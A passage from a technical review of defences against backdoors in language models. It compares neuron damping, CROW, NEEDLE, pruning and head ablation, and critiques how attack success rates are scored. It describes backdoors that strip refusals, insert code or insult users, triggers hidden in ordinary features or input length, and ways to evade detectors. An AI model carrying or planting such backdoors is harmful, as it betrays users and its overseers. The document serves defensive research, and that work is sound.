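DeCNIP has by far the lowest ASR and almost no effect on coding. It damped between 0.04 and 0.13 per cent of neurons, depending on the model and the attack. In Llama-2-7B the average share was 0.1 per cent, or about 350 neurons, whereas the Sophos share would give four or five. This difference is evidence that removing refusals relies on more of the network than reciting a fixed text does, but the evidence is weak because Li and colleagues chose their thresholds with that share in mind.

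The paper's headline average ASR of 2.90 per cent is for the substitute triggers that DeCNIP found by searching. The figure for the attackers' real triggers is more useful, since those are what an attacker would type. For the substitute triggers on Qwen3-8B, the summary table lists an ASR of 0.01 per cent, but the detailed results for the four attacks average 2.08 per cent. Using the detailed figure would raise the headline average to about 3.3 per cent. The error does not change the ranking, and the figures for the real triggers match in both tables.

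On Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning left an ASR of 2.1 per cent, which is better than DeCNIP's 4.4 per cent with the substitute triggers but worse than its 0.3 per cent with the real ones.

DeCNIP performed worst on Llama-2-7B, where the real triggers for VPI and JailbreakEdit still worked 16 per cent of the time. In the larger Llama-2-70B, the average ASR fell from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent. Li and colleagues present this large reduction as a sign that the method scales, though some attacks still succeeded. They report no coding or conversation scores for the larger model, so it is unclear whether the edit weakened those abilities.

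### What the comparison leaves open

Fine-tuning did well on three of the five models, but some of this success was illusory. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the ASR to 1.2 per cent, while the coding score fell from 75 to 0.4 per cent. A model that can no longer write a program may also be unable to give competent instructions for a crime. In one of the four backdoored Gemma models, fine-tuning reduced both the ASR and the score on everyday instructions to zero.

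On Qwen3-8B, however, fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 65 to 3 per cent, while the coding score fell only from 81 to 73. It also worked on the other three Gemma models without much damage. Its main weakness here was inconsistency, as more than half of the attacks still succeeded on the two Llama models.

The payload favored this kind of fine-tuning, because training a model to handle harmful requests safely counteracts a backdoor that removes refusals. It would have no obvious effect on a backdoor that inserts a malicious command into a program. All twenty backdoored models in the main tests had the same kind of payload, so the results also don't show whether DeCNIP works against backdoors that produce insults, malicious code or false answers.

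A defence could reduce the ASR in these tests by making the model refuse everything. DeCNIP did not do this, since the average score on everyday instructions barely changed, from 69.5 to 69.3 per cent. Testing on everyday instructions is one advantage of Li and colleagues' experiments over the Sophos ones, which measured clean performance only by having the model predict a single word.

The Sophos team disabled randomly chosen neurons as a control, which Li and colleagues did not do. The three pruning methods in the table are a poor substitute for this control. Compression pruning was not designed to find backdoors, and PURE and the gradient-based method did so much damage that their ASRs are hard to interpret. Damping a random 0.1 per cent of neurons would probably have had little effect on the backdoors, but it would have shown how much of DeCNIP's success comes from choosing the right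 neurons.

The researchers also tuned their own method more than some of the competing methods. They set DeCNIP's thresholds separately for each model, and they chose the damping factor after comparing results on the same sets of harmful requests used in the final test. They ran CROW and CleanGen with default settings. This is common practice, and it is unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one between 2.5 and 44.6 per cent. But CROW may perform better with careful tuning than it did in this comparison.

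### How CROW works

CROW's ASR of 44.6 per cent is surprising because Min and colleagues, who developed CROW, reported averages between 0.5 and 7 per cent. CROW does not disable neurons, but researchers often compare neuron removal with it, and these conflicting results show how much such comparisons depend on the details.

Min and colleagues observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's internal state change abruptly between layers, while a clean model's state changes smoothly. They measure this with the cosine similarity between the vectors in consecutive layers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, the consistency loss for a model with $N$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens is

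$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW imitates their effect. It takes a clean text and shifts every number in the tokens' initial vectors by a small amount, 0.1 in the experiments, in whichever direction increases the loss. It then trains the model to keep the loss low despite this disturbance, while still predicting the clean text well. The combined objective is

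$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the consistency loss on the disturbed text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the defence. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with DeCNIP's damping factor.) The training needs 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one data-centre GPU.

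The reasoning is that a trigger starts as a small change in the input and grows as it passes through the layers. Over 32 layers, a change that grew by 10 per cent per layer would end up 21 times as large, while one that grew by 1 per cent per layer would end up less than 1.5 times as large. Limiting the growth should therefore keep the trigger from controlling the output. But layers also do useful work by changing the internal state, so a penalty on change can restrict what the model can compute.

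In Min and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, CROW reduced the average ASR of five insult backdoors from 33 to 0.5 per cent. It lowered the average for five backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests to 4.7 per cent. It also cut the ASR of a backdoor triggered by mentions of Joe Biden from 38 to 0.6 per cent. Without the disturbance, the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor still worked 49 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the full method.

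### Why papers disagree about CROW

The payload may explain part of the gap between these figures and Li and colleagues'. Min and colleagues did not test backdoors that remove refusals, but they did test CROW on a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat model, using strings optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. With $\alpha$ at 5.5, CROW reduced the success rate of these strings from 63 to 42 per cent. In Li and colleagues' tests on the same model, CROW reduced the average ASR from 82 to 52 per cent. Both are cuts of about a third. CROW may be weak against attacks that bypass refusals, whether or not they use a backdoor.

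The method of inserting the backdoors does not explain the gap. Min and colleagues tested only backdoors created by poisoning training data, while two of Li and colleagues' four attacks edit the weights. But on Llama-2-7B, CROW left higher attack success rates for the two data-poisoning attacks, VPI and Sleeper Agent, than for either weight-editing attack.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compared CROW with their own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights to remove a direction associated with the backdoor. They used the same kinds of payload as Min and colleagues, with two triggers for each. After CROW, the average ASR was 5 per cent on Gemma-3-4B and 63 per cent on Qwen3-4B. The next table shows ASRs after CROW from both studies, with Min and colleagues' averages in the first column of figures.

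| Payload | Llama-2-7B or CodeLlama-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Refusals | 4.7% | 13.0% | 93.0% |
| Inserted code | 0.9% | 1.3% | 91.3% |

On Gemma, the results are close to the original ones. On Qwen, CROW removed the insults but hardly affected the other two payloads. The average ASR across the six attacks was 63 per cent, but each attack had an ASR either below 11 per cent or above 86 per cent.

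The settings could explain the results for the refusal backdoors. Min and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 11 against refusals and 5.5 against the other payloads, because refusals proved harder to remove. Kim and colleagues used 5.5 for refusals as well. The lower $\alpha$ cannot be the whole explanation, because the same setting left an ASR of only 13 per cent on Gemma.

The same setting also seems to have a weaker effect on Qwen. Kim and colleagues measured how much each defence changed a model's next-token probabilities on clean text, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. For the refusal backdoors, CROW produced a divergence of about 0.04 on Qwen and 0.3 on Gemma. For the insult backdoors on Qwen, which CROW did remove, the divergence was about 0.7. CROW may have failed to remove the refusal backdoors from Qwen largely because it barely changed the model.

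This explanation works less well for the inserted code. There the divergence was about 0.09 on Qwen and 0.17 on Gemma, a much smaller difference, yet the ASR was 91 per cent on Qwen and 1 per cent on Gemma. The papers also used different backdoors. Min and colleagues' payload was a harmless line that prints "pwned", and they poisoned less than 1 per cent of a large instruction dataset. Kim and colleagues' payload was a fake secret key, which appeared in 40 per cent of the training examples. They also trained the model to ignore the trigger unless the user asked for code. A backdoor trained on so many examples may be harder to remove, although CROW did remove it from Gemma.

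A defender might respond by increasing $\alpha$, but this can degrade the model. In Min and colleagues' own tests on CodeLlama-7B, raising it from 5.5 to 11 lowered the conversation score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10. Even at the lower setting, Kim and colleagues' Gemma models lost an average of 15 per cent of their benchmark performance, and the share of harmful requests they answered rose by 20 percentage points. One model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 74 to 32 per cent.

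Choosing the right strength is also hard without knowing the trigger. Min and colleagues report that CROW initially left an ASR of 20 per cent for one refusal backdoor on Llama-2-7B, and that raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought it below 3 per cent. They could tell that the first setting was too weak because they had the trigger. A defender with only the finished model would see the same clean performance at both settings and have no reason to prefer the second. CROW's practical appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the trigger, but Min and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ needs careful tuning.

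### Rankings that depend on the model

BD-VAX, which resets the neurons that change when backdoors are deliberately planted, also did worse in Kim and colleagues' tests than in Li and Kim's. Li and Kim had reduced the average ASR of five refusal backdoors on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 7 per cent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, refusal backdoors still had an average ASR of 84 per cent on Gemma and 29 per cent on Qwen after BD-VAX was applied. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors whose payloads differed from those of the backdoors under test, a mismatch that had also weakened the method in Li and Kim's experiments.

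CROW left a lower average attack success rate than BD-VAX on Gemma (5 per cent versus 38 per cent) but a higher one on Qwen (63 per cent versus 28 per cent).

The fine-tuning in these comparisons was not all of the same kind. Li and colleagues trained on safety data, which left an average ASR of 23 per cent. Kim and colleagues trained on 100 ordinary instructions, which left averages of 69 per cent on Gemma and 65 per cent on Qwen, with individual results ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Min and colleagues also used 100 ordinary instructions. On Llama-2-13B, this reduced the ASR of the refusal backdoor with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from 91 to 1 per cent, but left that of the refusal backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" at 85 per cent.

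DeCNIP's results cover more model families than CROW's original results and also include backdoors made by editing weights. But like CROW's first results, they come from the researchers who designed the method, and Kim and colleagues did not include DeCNIP in their comparison. The most informative next test would be for another group to run DeCNIP with fixed settings on new models and on payloads other than the loss of refusals.

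## Why some backdoors survive the loss of neurons

Disabling neurons removes a backdoor without harming the model only if the backdoor is concentrated, meaning that a small number of neurons produce most of its effect, and separable, meaning that those neurons do little else. If thousands of neurons each carry a small part of a backdoor, it can survive the loss of a few hundred. If it depends on a handful of neurons that the model also needs for ordinary grammar, disabling them will stop the payload but ruin the grammar as well.

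Hughes and colleagues point out that general abilities come from pretraining on diverse text, which gives a model many overlapping ways to do the same thing. A backdoor usually comes from short, narrow fine-tuning, so it might occupy only a small part of the network. If so, deleting parts of the model should destroy the backdoor faster than it destroys general ability. Hughes and colleagues tested this on the ToxScreen models.

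### Pruning half the model

The backdoored models were pruned in five ways. Two methods removed whole attention heads or whole MLP layers. Two removed the weights closest to zero, either across the entire network or layer by layer. The last removed weights at random. Each method deleted 10, 50 or 90 per cent of its targets. General ability was measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25. The main results below are approximate.

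| Payload | Pruning | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals | None | 21% | 0.6 |
| Loss of refusals | Half of attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Loss of refusals | Half of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Loss of refusals | Half of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | None | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative tone | Half of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |
| Negative tone | 90 per cent | 61–81% | 0.24 |

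Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoors were partly separable from general ability. Removing half of the heads or MLP layers cut the ASR by half to two-thirds, while the models kept about 75 per cent of their MMLU score. The MMLU figure understates the loss of ability, because random guessing alone would keep more than 40 per cent of the score. The models lost about 40 per cent of the part of their score above chance, so the backdoors weakened only a little more than general ability did.

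The refusal backdoors were also weak to begin with. Even the strongest one in the 4-billion-parameter model worked only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the larger backdoored models complied with 23 to 45 per cent of harmful requests without any trigger. Part of the 21 per cent may therefore be ordinary compliance, and part of the fall may have occurred because damaged models could not write a usable answer.

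The backdoors that produce a negative tone did not weaken faster than general ability. With half of the heads or MLP layers removed, the ASR had fallen by 43 per cent, and the margin by which the models beat guessing on MMLU had fallen by about as much. With 90 per cent removed, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the ASR was higher than before any pruning.

One explanation is that pruning removed whatever normally keeps the model's tone neutral but left enough of the backdoor to make it negative. Similarly, in the toy models described earlier, averaging one attention module made the text more negative. But the rise may also come from the scoring, because another language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative and may have mislabeled broken text. Running the pruned models without the trigger would help to settle this. If they scored just as high, the cause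 would be damage from pruning rather than the backdoor.

None of the five methods selected neurons for their role in the backdoor, so the experiment tests whether backdoors are more fragile than general ability. Pruning a well-chosen set of neurons might still remove the negative tone. But the result is evidence that defenders can't rely on pruning heavily, without looking for the backdoor, and stopping when the model's general ability starts to decline.

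Hughes and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the results for the two payloads were reversed. They trained backdoors into models while penalising any change from how the original model processed and answered clean inputs. A backdoor with its own neurons should be easy to train under this penalty, because those neurons could stay inactive on clean inputs. The negative-tone backdoors mostly formed, with an average ASR of about 68 per cent outside the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training broke. The refusal backdoors mostly failed to form, with an average ASR of about 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without the penalty.

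By this test, the refusal backdoors are the ones entangled with ordinary processing. The two results are compatible, because a backdoor can leave activations on clean inputs unchanged and still use the same neurons as those inputs, as long as the trigger activates them differently. A defender who prunes needs the backdoor to use separate neurons, and unchanged activations on clean inputs don't guarantee that.

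### MLP blocks and attention heads

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), Lamparth and Reuel located backdoors mainly in early MLP blocks, but their toy models had only three layers. An insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat was much less localized, since Li and Kim had to restore at least 12 of the model's 32 blocks to remove it.

Attention heads also matter in models of this size. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by their causal indirect effect and found that ablating about 3 per cent of them reduced the ASR by more than 90 per cent. In Llama-2-7B, 3 per cent is about 30 heads. As noted earlier, a refusal backdoor in that model still worked every time after losing its top four heads. A defender who tested only a few heads and saw no change could wrongly conclude that heads don't matter.

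One attention head in Llama-2-7B has about as many weights as 170 MLP neurons, so removing 30 heads deletes as many weights as removing about 5,000 neurons. By comparison, DeCNIP damped around 350 neurons in the same model.

Lin and colleagues also disrupted attention heads one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024". Before they planted their own backdoors, layer 18 was the most sensitive, and disrupting a single head there lowered the ASR by about 40 per cent. After planting, layer 4 was the most sensitive, and disrupting a head there lowered the ASR by about 94 per cent on average.

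| Trigger tested | Average fall in ASR | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's trigger, before planting | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Attacker's trigger, after planting | 93.6% | 72.4% | 99.2% |
| Planted trigger 1 | 53.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
| Planted trigger 2 | 47.8% | 38.8% | 51.4% |

Lin and colleagues see this as evidence that backdoors concentrate in critical layers. However, when they disrupted a head before planting the backdoor, the effect was almost the same whichever head in the layer they chose. If one head stored the backdoor, disrupting it should have had a much larger effect than disrupting the others. The similarity suggests that the backdoor depended on the layer as a whole, or that any disturbance there interfered with it. Most attacks would still have succeeded after the loss of any one head.

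These experiments show where a backdoor can be interrupted, which may not be where it is stored. Suppose attention heads carry information about the trigger to the end of the prompt, where MLP neurons use it to produce the payload. Disabling either group would stop the attack. Evidence that the heads matter is therefore not evidence against the neurons' role, and a defender can disable whichever group's loss harms the model's performance less.

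Yu and colleagues also combined the outputs of their highest-ranked heads into a single vector. Applying this vector at one point inside the model could raise the ASR to nearly 100 per cent on clean inputs or reduce it to nearly zero on triggered ones. This suggests that the rest of the network responds to the direction in which the heads jointly push the residual stream, and that no single head is essential.

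### One direction across many neurons

A backdoor that works through a direction in the residual stream can be simple to describe and still survive the removal of neurons. Suppose that when the trigger is present, 2,000 neurons each push the residual stream by 0.005 along this direction, for a total of 10, and that the payload appears whenever the total exceeds 4. Disabling 350 of these neurons reduces the total to 8.25, so the payload still appears.

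A defender who knows the direction can instead remove it from all 2,000 neurons at once. If $b$ is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, and $w$ is the down vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, the edit is

$$w' = w-(b\cdot w)\,b .$$

Each neuron stays active and continues to write in every other direction.

NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, builds on this idea. It requires the trigger, because the defender finds the direction by comparing triggered and ordinary answers. At each layer $\ell$, the defender averages the residual stream over the tokens of the answers to triggered prompts, which gives $\mu^{t}_\ell$, and does the same for ordinary prompts, which gives $\mu^{o}_\ell$. The difference between the averages is $\delta_\ell=\mu^{t}_\ell-\mu^{o}_\ell$. The defender then removes the part of this difference that points along the ordinary average:

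$$\tilde b_\ell=\delta_\ell-\frac{\mu^{o}_\ell\cdot\delta_\ell}{\lVert\mu^{o}_\ell\rVert^2}\,\mu^{o}_\ell,\qquad b_\ell=\frac{\tilde b_\ell}{\lVert\tilde b_\ell\rVert}.$$

Without this step, the edit would also delete some of what the model writes on all text.

The backdoor's direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it outright would weaken refusals. To avoid this, the defender compares refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts and extracts four perpendicular refusal directions. These form the columns of a matrix $R_\ell$. The part of $b_\ell$ that lies outside them is

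$$u_\ell=b_\ell-R_\ell R_\ell^{\top}b_\ell .$$

The defender then edits each output matrix $W_\ell$, whose columns in the MLP are the neurons' down vectors:

$$W'_\ell=W_\ell-\frac{u_\ell\,(b_\ell^{\top}W_\ell)}{\lVert u_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

After this edit, the matrix writes nothing along $b_\ell$, and what it writes along the refusal directions is unchanged.

For example, in two dimensions, let the backdoor direction be $b=(0.8,\,0.6)$, let the second coordinate be the only refusal direction, and let a neuron's down vector be $w=(1,\,2)$. The neuron writes $b\cdot w=2$ along the backdoor direction. The simple edit changes $w$ to $(-0.6,\,0.8)$, which removes the backdoor but cuts the refusal coordinate from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE's version uses $u=(0.8,\,0)$ and gives $(-1.5,\,2)$. This vector also writes nothing along $b$, since $-1.5\times0.8+2\times0.6=0$. It keeps the refusal coordinate at 2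 but changes the first coordinate more than the simple edit does.

The defender edits the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34, starting with the lowest layer and recomputing the activations after each one. Edits in lower layers change the inputs to higher layers, which makes the refusal components drift. To correct the drift, the defender makes a second, small change to each MLP output matrix that writes nothing along the backdoor direction. The defender calculates this change by linear regression, so the method doesn't train the model further.

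Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger, named BadNet and Sleeper after earlier attacks, with each of three payloads. NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.50 to 1.67 per cent on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08 to 5.00 per cent on Qwen3-4B. The fairest comparison is with overwrite fine-tuning, because it also uses the trigger. This method trains the model on ordinary instructions with the trigger inserted and the normal answers kept, and it left average ASRs of 29.4 and 29.6 per cent. The individual attacks had these ASRs afterwards.

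| Payload and trigger | Gemma: NEEDLE | Gemma: overwriting | Qwen: NEEDLE | Qwen: overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, BadNet | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insults, Sleeper | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusals, BadNet | 0.0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusals, Sleeper | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Inserted code, BadNet | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% | 85.5% |
| Inserted code, Sleeper | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

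NEEDLE's lower average comes entirely from its results on inserted code. Overwriting did as well or better against insults and, with one narrow exception, against refusals. Overwriting probably failed on inserted code because its training examples were general instructions. Kim and colleagues had taught these models to ignore the trigger unless the user asked for code, so the models already answered most of these examples normally. Overwriting with coding requests might have worked much better.

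NEEDLE did worst against backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests. Their payload is a refusal, so much of the backdoor's direction lies within the refusal directions that the method protects. In the two-dimensional example, a backdoor direction of $(0.2,\,0.98)$ would leave only 0.2 outside the refusal direction. The edit would have to be four times as large to cancel the same amount of backdoor signal. If the backdoor's direction lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

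Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction largely captures a backdoor's behaviour, although there is actually one direction for each edited layer. These directions were easy to find because the model's payload was one fixed insult, one fixed refusal or one kind of secret key, so the triggered answers were nearly all alike and differed from ordinary answers in a consistent way. A backdoor that makes a model comply with many different harmful requests doesn't produce such similar answers, so one direction per layer may not capture it.

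The edit's success also doesn't show how many neurons the backdoor used. NEEDLE changes every neuron that writes along the direction, but a few of them may have supplied most of the signal. On the same models, resetting neurons with BD-VAX left ASRs of 38 and 28 per cent, which fits a backdoor spread over many neurons. But BD-VAX had to choose its neurons without the trigger, so it may have missed the right ones. Kim and colleagues could test this by ranking neurons by how much each contributes along $b_\ell$, then disabling them one by one until the payload stops.

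### Fewer than ten inactive neurons

At the opposite extreme, *Lazare, veni foras* (Microsoft, November 2026) showed that a backdoor can sit in fewer than ten normally inactive neurons. Such a backdoor is highly concentrated, and also separable because the model hardly uses those neurons for anything else. A defender who knew which ones they were could delete them with almost no harm to the model's other abilities.

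The backdoor's neurons are hard to find. Planting a second backdoor by fine-tuning may not help, since training could put it in quite different neurons from those an attacker picked by hand. Fine-pruning looks more promising because it deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The Microsoft researchers call it the defence most closely related to their work and agree that these neurons are candidates for deletion. But they say this does not establish whether any particular pruning rule would remove the payload, and they report no pruning test. Neurons in a modern language model are inactive to varying degrees, so the result would depend on how the rule ranked them and how many it deleted.

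One detector for edited models looks for unusual patterns in the weights of individual neurons, such as weights much larger or smaller than those of other neurons in the layer. It does not need a clean copy of the model for comparison. In the test set, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent).

Two AI models also inspected the weights directly, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 per cent of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged only one of 103 clean ones, but it gave no answer for the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an answer for nearly every model. It correctly classified 93 per cent of the clean models, but also classified 41 per cent of the edited ones as clean.

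All the edited models were made from three base models using one family of edits, and the detector was trained on other examples from that family. An attacker who knew about the detector might be able to avoid the patterns it detects. False alarms would also be a burden. If one downloaded model in a thousand had such a backdoor, a detector with these error rates would flag about 106 clean models for every backdoored one it caught.

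*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires comparing its weights with the originals. The backdoor edits should stand out in this comparison because they change a few weight vectors by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights. But if a defender has the original model, the simplest remedy is to use it instead of removing neurons.

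### Triggers made of ordinary features

A model has little other use for a trigger such as "Ahihihihihi", so the neurons that recognise it may do nothing else. But a model already needs to recognise style, topic and sentence structure. For example, it must recognise slang to answer it properly. If an attacker uses slang as the trigger, the backdoor only has to connect that existing ability to the payload. Disabling the neurons that detect slang would stop the payload, but it would also make the model worse at understanding slang.

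In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested two triggers of this kind on BERT, a small language model, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One trigger was a sentence pattern in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the main clause. The other was a biblical or poetic style. The payload was a positive label on a negative review.

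The researchers compared six ways of choosing attention heads to prune, none of which needed the trigger. Most ranked heads by measures taken on clean reviews, such as the size of the gradient or the variance of the head, and removed those that seemed least important. One used reinforcement learning to choose heads, and another pruned at random to build several models that worked together. The methods that pruned step by step stopped if accuracy on clean reviews fell below 85 per cent. The following table gives the share of negative reviews that the classifier still labelled positive, with two kinds of fine-tuning for comparison.

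| Method | Sentence-pattern trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with sparsity penalty | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer by layer, by variance | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random, several models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Uncertainty-based | 37.4% | 29.5% |

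Chapagain and colleagues conclude that pruning is a possible defence, but the best pruning method for each trigger was barely better than fine-tuning with larger steps and no pruning. The differences were 1.6 and 0.1 percentage points, while that fine-tuning's results varied by nearly 4 points between runs.

Some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because rewriting a bad review in the style of the Bible could also confuse a clean classifier. Without a clean classifier's error rate on the same rewritten reviews, it is hard to say how much of the backdoor survived.

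Even so, we would expect weak results if the backdoor uses some of the same heads as ordinary reading. A classifier needs to follow sentence structure to tell whether a review is favourable, so the heads that do this rank as important on clean reviews, and pruning keeps them. The limit on lost accuracy, which keeps the model useful, would then also protect a backdoor that uses these heads.

A ToxScreen backdoor shows how a trigger can become linked to a concept the model already has. Hughes and colleagues trained models to drop their refusals in response to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. Hughes and colleagues infer that the model had generalised from the training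 phrases to prominent American politicians.

If the backdoor relies on the model's ordinary representation of politicians, benign subtraction presents the same dilemma as it does for the backdoor that switches to French. Depending on the benign text, it either removes the shared neurons from the list or keeps them, and noising them damages the model's knowledge of politics.

Backdoors triggered by input length are an even harder case. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors that respond when the input reaches a certain number of tokens, regardless of content. A long conversation can therefore trigger the payload without anyone typing an unusual word. A transformer has to represent the positions of tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and those positions also carry information about the input's length. Wen and colleagues found that the backdoor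 responded to the relative positions that the attention mechanism receives, not to padding or the physical length of the sequence. A defender could not remove this information without also destroying the model's ability to track word order.

It may still be possible to break the link between the ordinary feature and the payload. Some neurons could serve only that link, even if none serve only to detect the feature. Retraining can also weaken the link while leaving the shared neurons in place, as CROW apparently did with Min and colleagues' backdoor triggered by mentions of Joe Biden. Backdoors triggered by a topic are therefore not always hard to remove, but a method that can only switch neurons off has to find the neurons that make the link and spare those that detect the topic.

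## Measuring whether a known backdoor is gone, and what else changed

A defender who knows the trigger can test a repaired model by running triggered prompts and counting how often the payload appears. Almost every result so far is a count of this kind. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) formally defines an attack as successful only if the model's answer matches the output the attacker specified.

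A match is easy to recognise when the payload is a label such as "World". When it is free text, researchers need a rule for what counts as a match, and each rule leads to different errors. The rules below come from Yu et al. and Kim et al.

| Study and payload | The attack succeeds if the answer contains | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, refusals | One fixed sentence | Misses a refusal in other words |
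| Yu, loss of refusals | No phrase from a list of refusals | Counts gibberish as a success |
| Kim, refusals | Any of several phrases, such as "sorry" or "will not" | Counts "roses will not flower in deep shade" |
| Kim, inserted code | The exact fake key | Misses a key with one changed character |

Yu and colleagues' two rules for measuring attack success rate (ASR) give opposite results when an edit breaks the model. If the model could write only gibberish, the ASR would fall to zero for the refusal backdoor and rise to 100 per cent for the backdoor that removes refusals.

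Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, had another language model judge whether each answer was a refusal, which avoided the problem of fixed wording. They also ran the same triggered prompts through models that never had the backdoor. Those models refused 0 to 1.5 per cent of the prompts, which is about the lowest rate one could expect from a repaired model.

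### Reworded refusals

Yu and colleagues mainly report that zeroing about 3 per cent of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 90 per cent. Their detailed results support this for only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor, both on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the ASR before and after zeroing the 32 highest-scoring heads.

| Payload | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
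|---|---|---|---|---|
| False label | 100% | 9.7% | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Refusals | 100% | 69.5% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Loss of refusals | 75.8% | 3.5% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

In 2026 another researcher repeated the refusal experiments on the same two models and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The original tests had reused prompts from the backdoor's training data, so the replication used 256 new ones. The results were similar by the original measure. With 32 heads zeroed, the ASR was 65 per cent on Llama and 74 per cent on Qwen.

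The researcher then sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. A strange answer was correct but included something irrelevant or a small typo. On Llama, about 99 per cent of the answers were still refusals, so the real success rate was about 1 per cent. Zeroing the heads had seemed to stop about a third of the attacks, but in 58 of the 256 answers the model had merely written some version of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and nearly all the others that had seemed cured were refusals too.

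The edit changed the wording of the refusal, but the model still refused. The Sophos measure, recall of the payload's words, would have detected the most common rewording, "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", because it keeps five of the original eight words. It would have missed "Unfortunately, this is not possible", which keeps none.

The replication also tested adding the top heads' average outputs into one vector and subtracting it at a single layer. Yu and colleagues had reported that this reduced the ASR of the refusal backdoor from 100 to 4.7 per cent on Llama and to 25 per cent on Qwen. In the replication, the ASR on Llama was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5 per cent of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which the scoring rule counted as a cure.

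Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced the most good answers. It gave ten times as many as layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. A defender who relied on the attack success rate would therefore have chosen a worse edit and overestimated its success.

### The behavioural attack success rate

To measure whether the model had gone back to giving useful answers, the replication introduced the behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

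$$\mathrm{BASR}=1-\frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Here $g_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good answers on triggered inputs after removal, and $g_{\text{expected}}$ is the share when there is no trigger. The division matters because we can't expect removing a backdoor to make a model better than it was. Even without the trigger, only 65.63 per cent of the Llama model's answers were good, partly because the fine-tuning data were poor.

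After the vector was subtracted at the best layer, 30.47 per cent of Llama's answers to triggered prompts were good, so the BASR was 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6 per cent.

| Model | Good answers after removal | Good answers expected | BASR before | BASR after | Reduction in BASR | Reduction in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.47% | 65.63% | 100% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.70% | 73.83% | 99.5% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

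This comparison favours the vector method, because the BASR figures come from the layer with the most good answers. At layer 20 of the Llama model, a tenth as many good answers would mean about 3 per cent good answers and a BASR of about 95 per cent. The ASR there was below 5 per cent.

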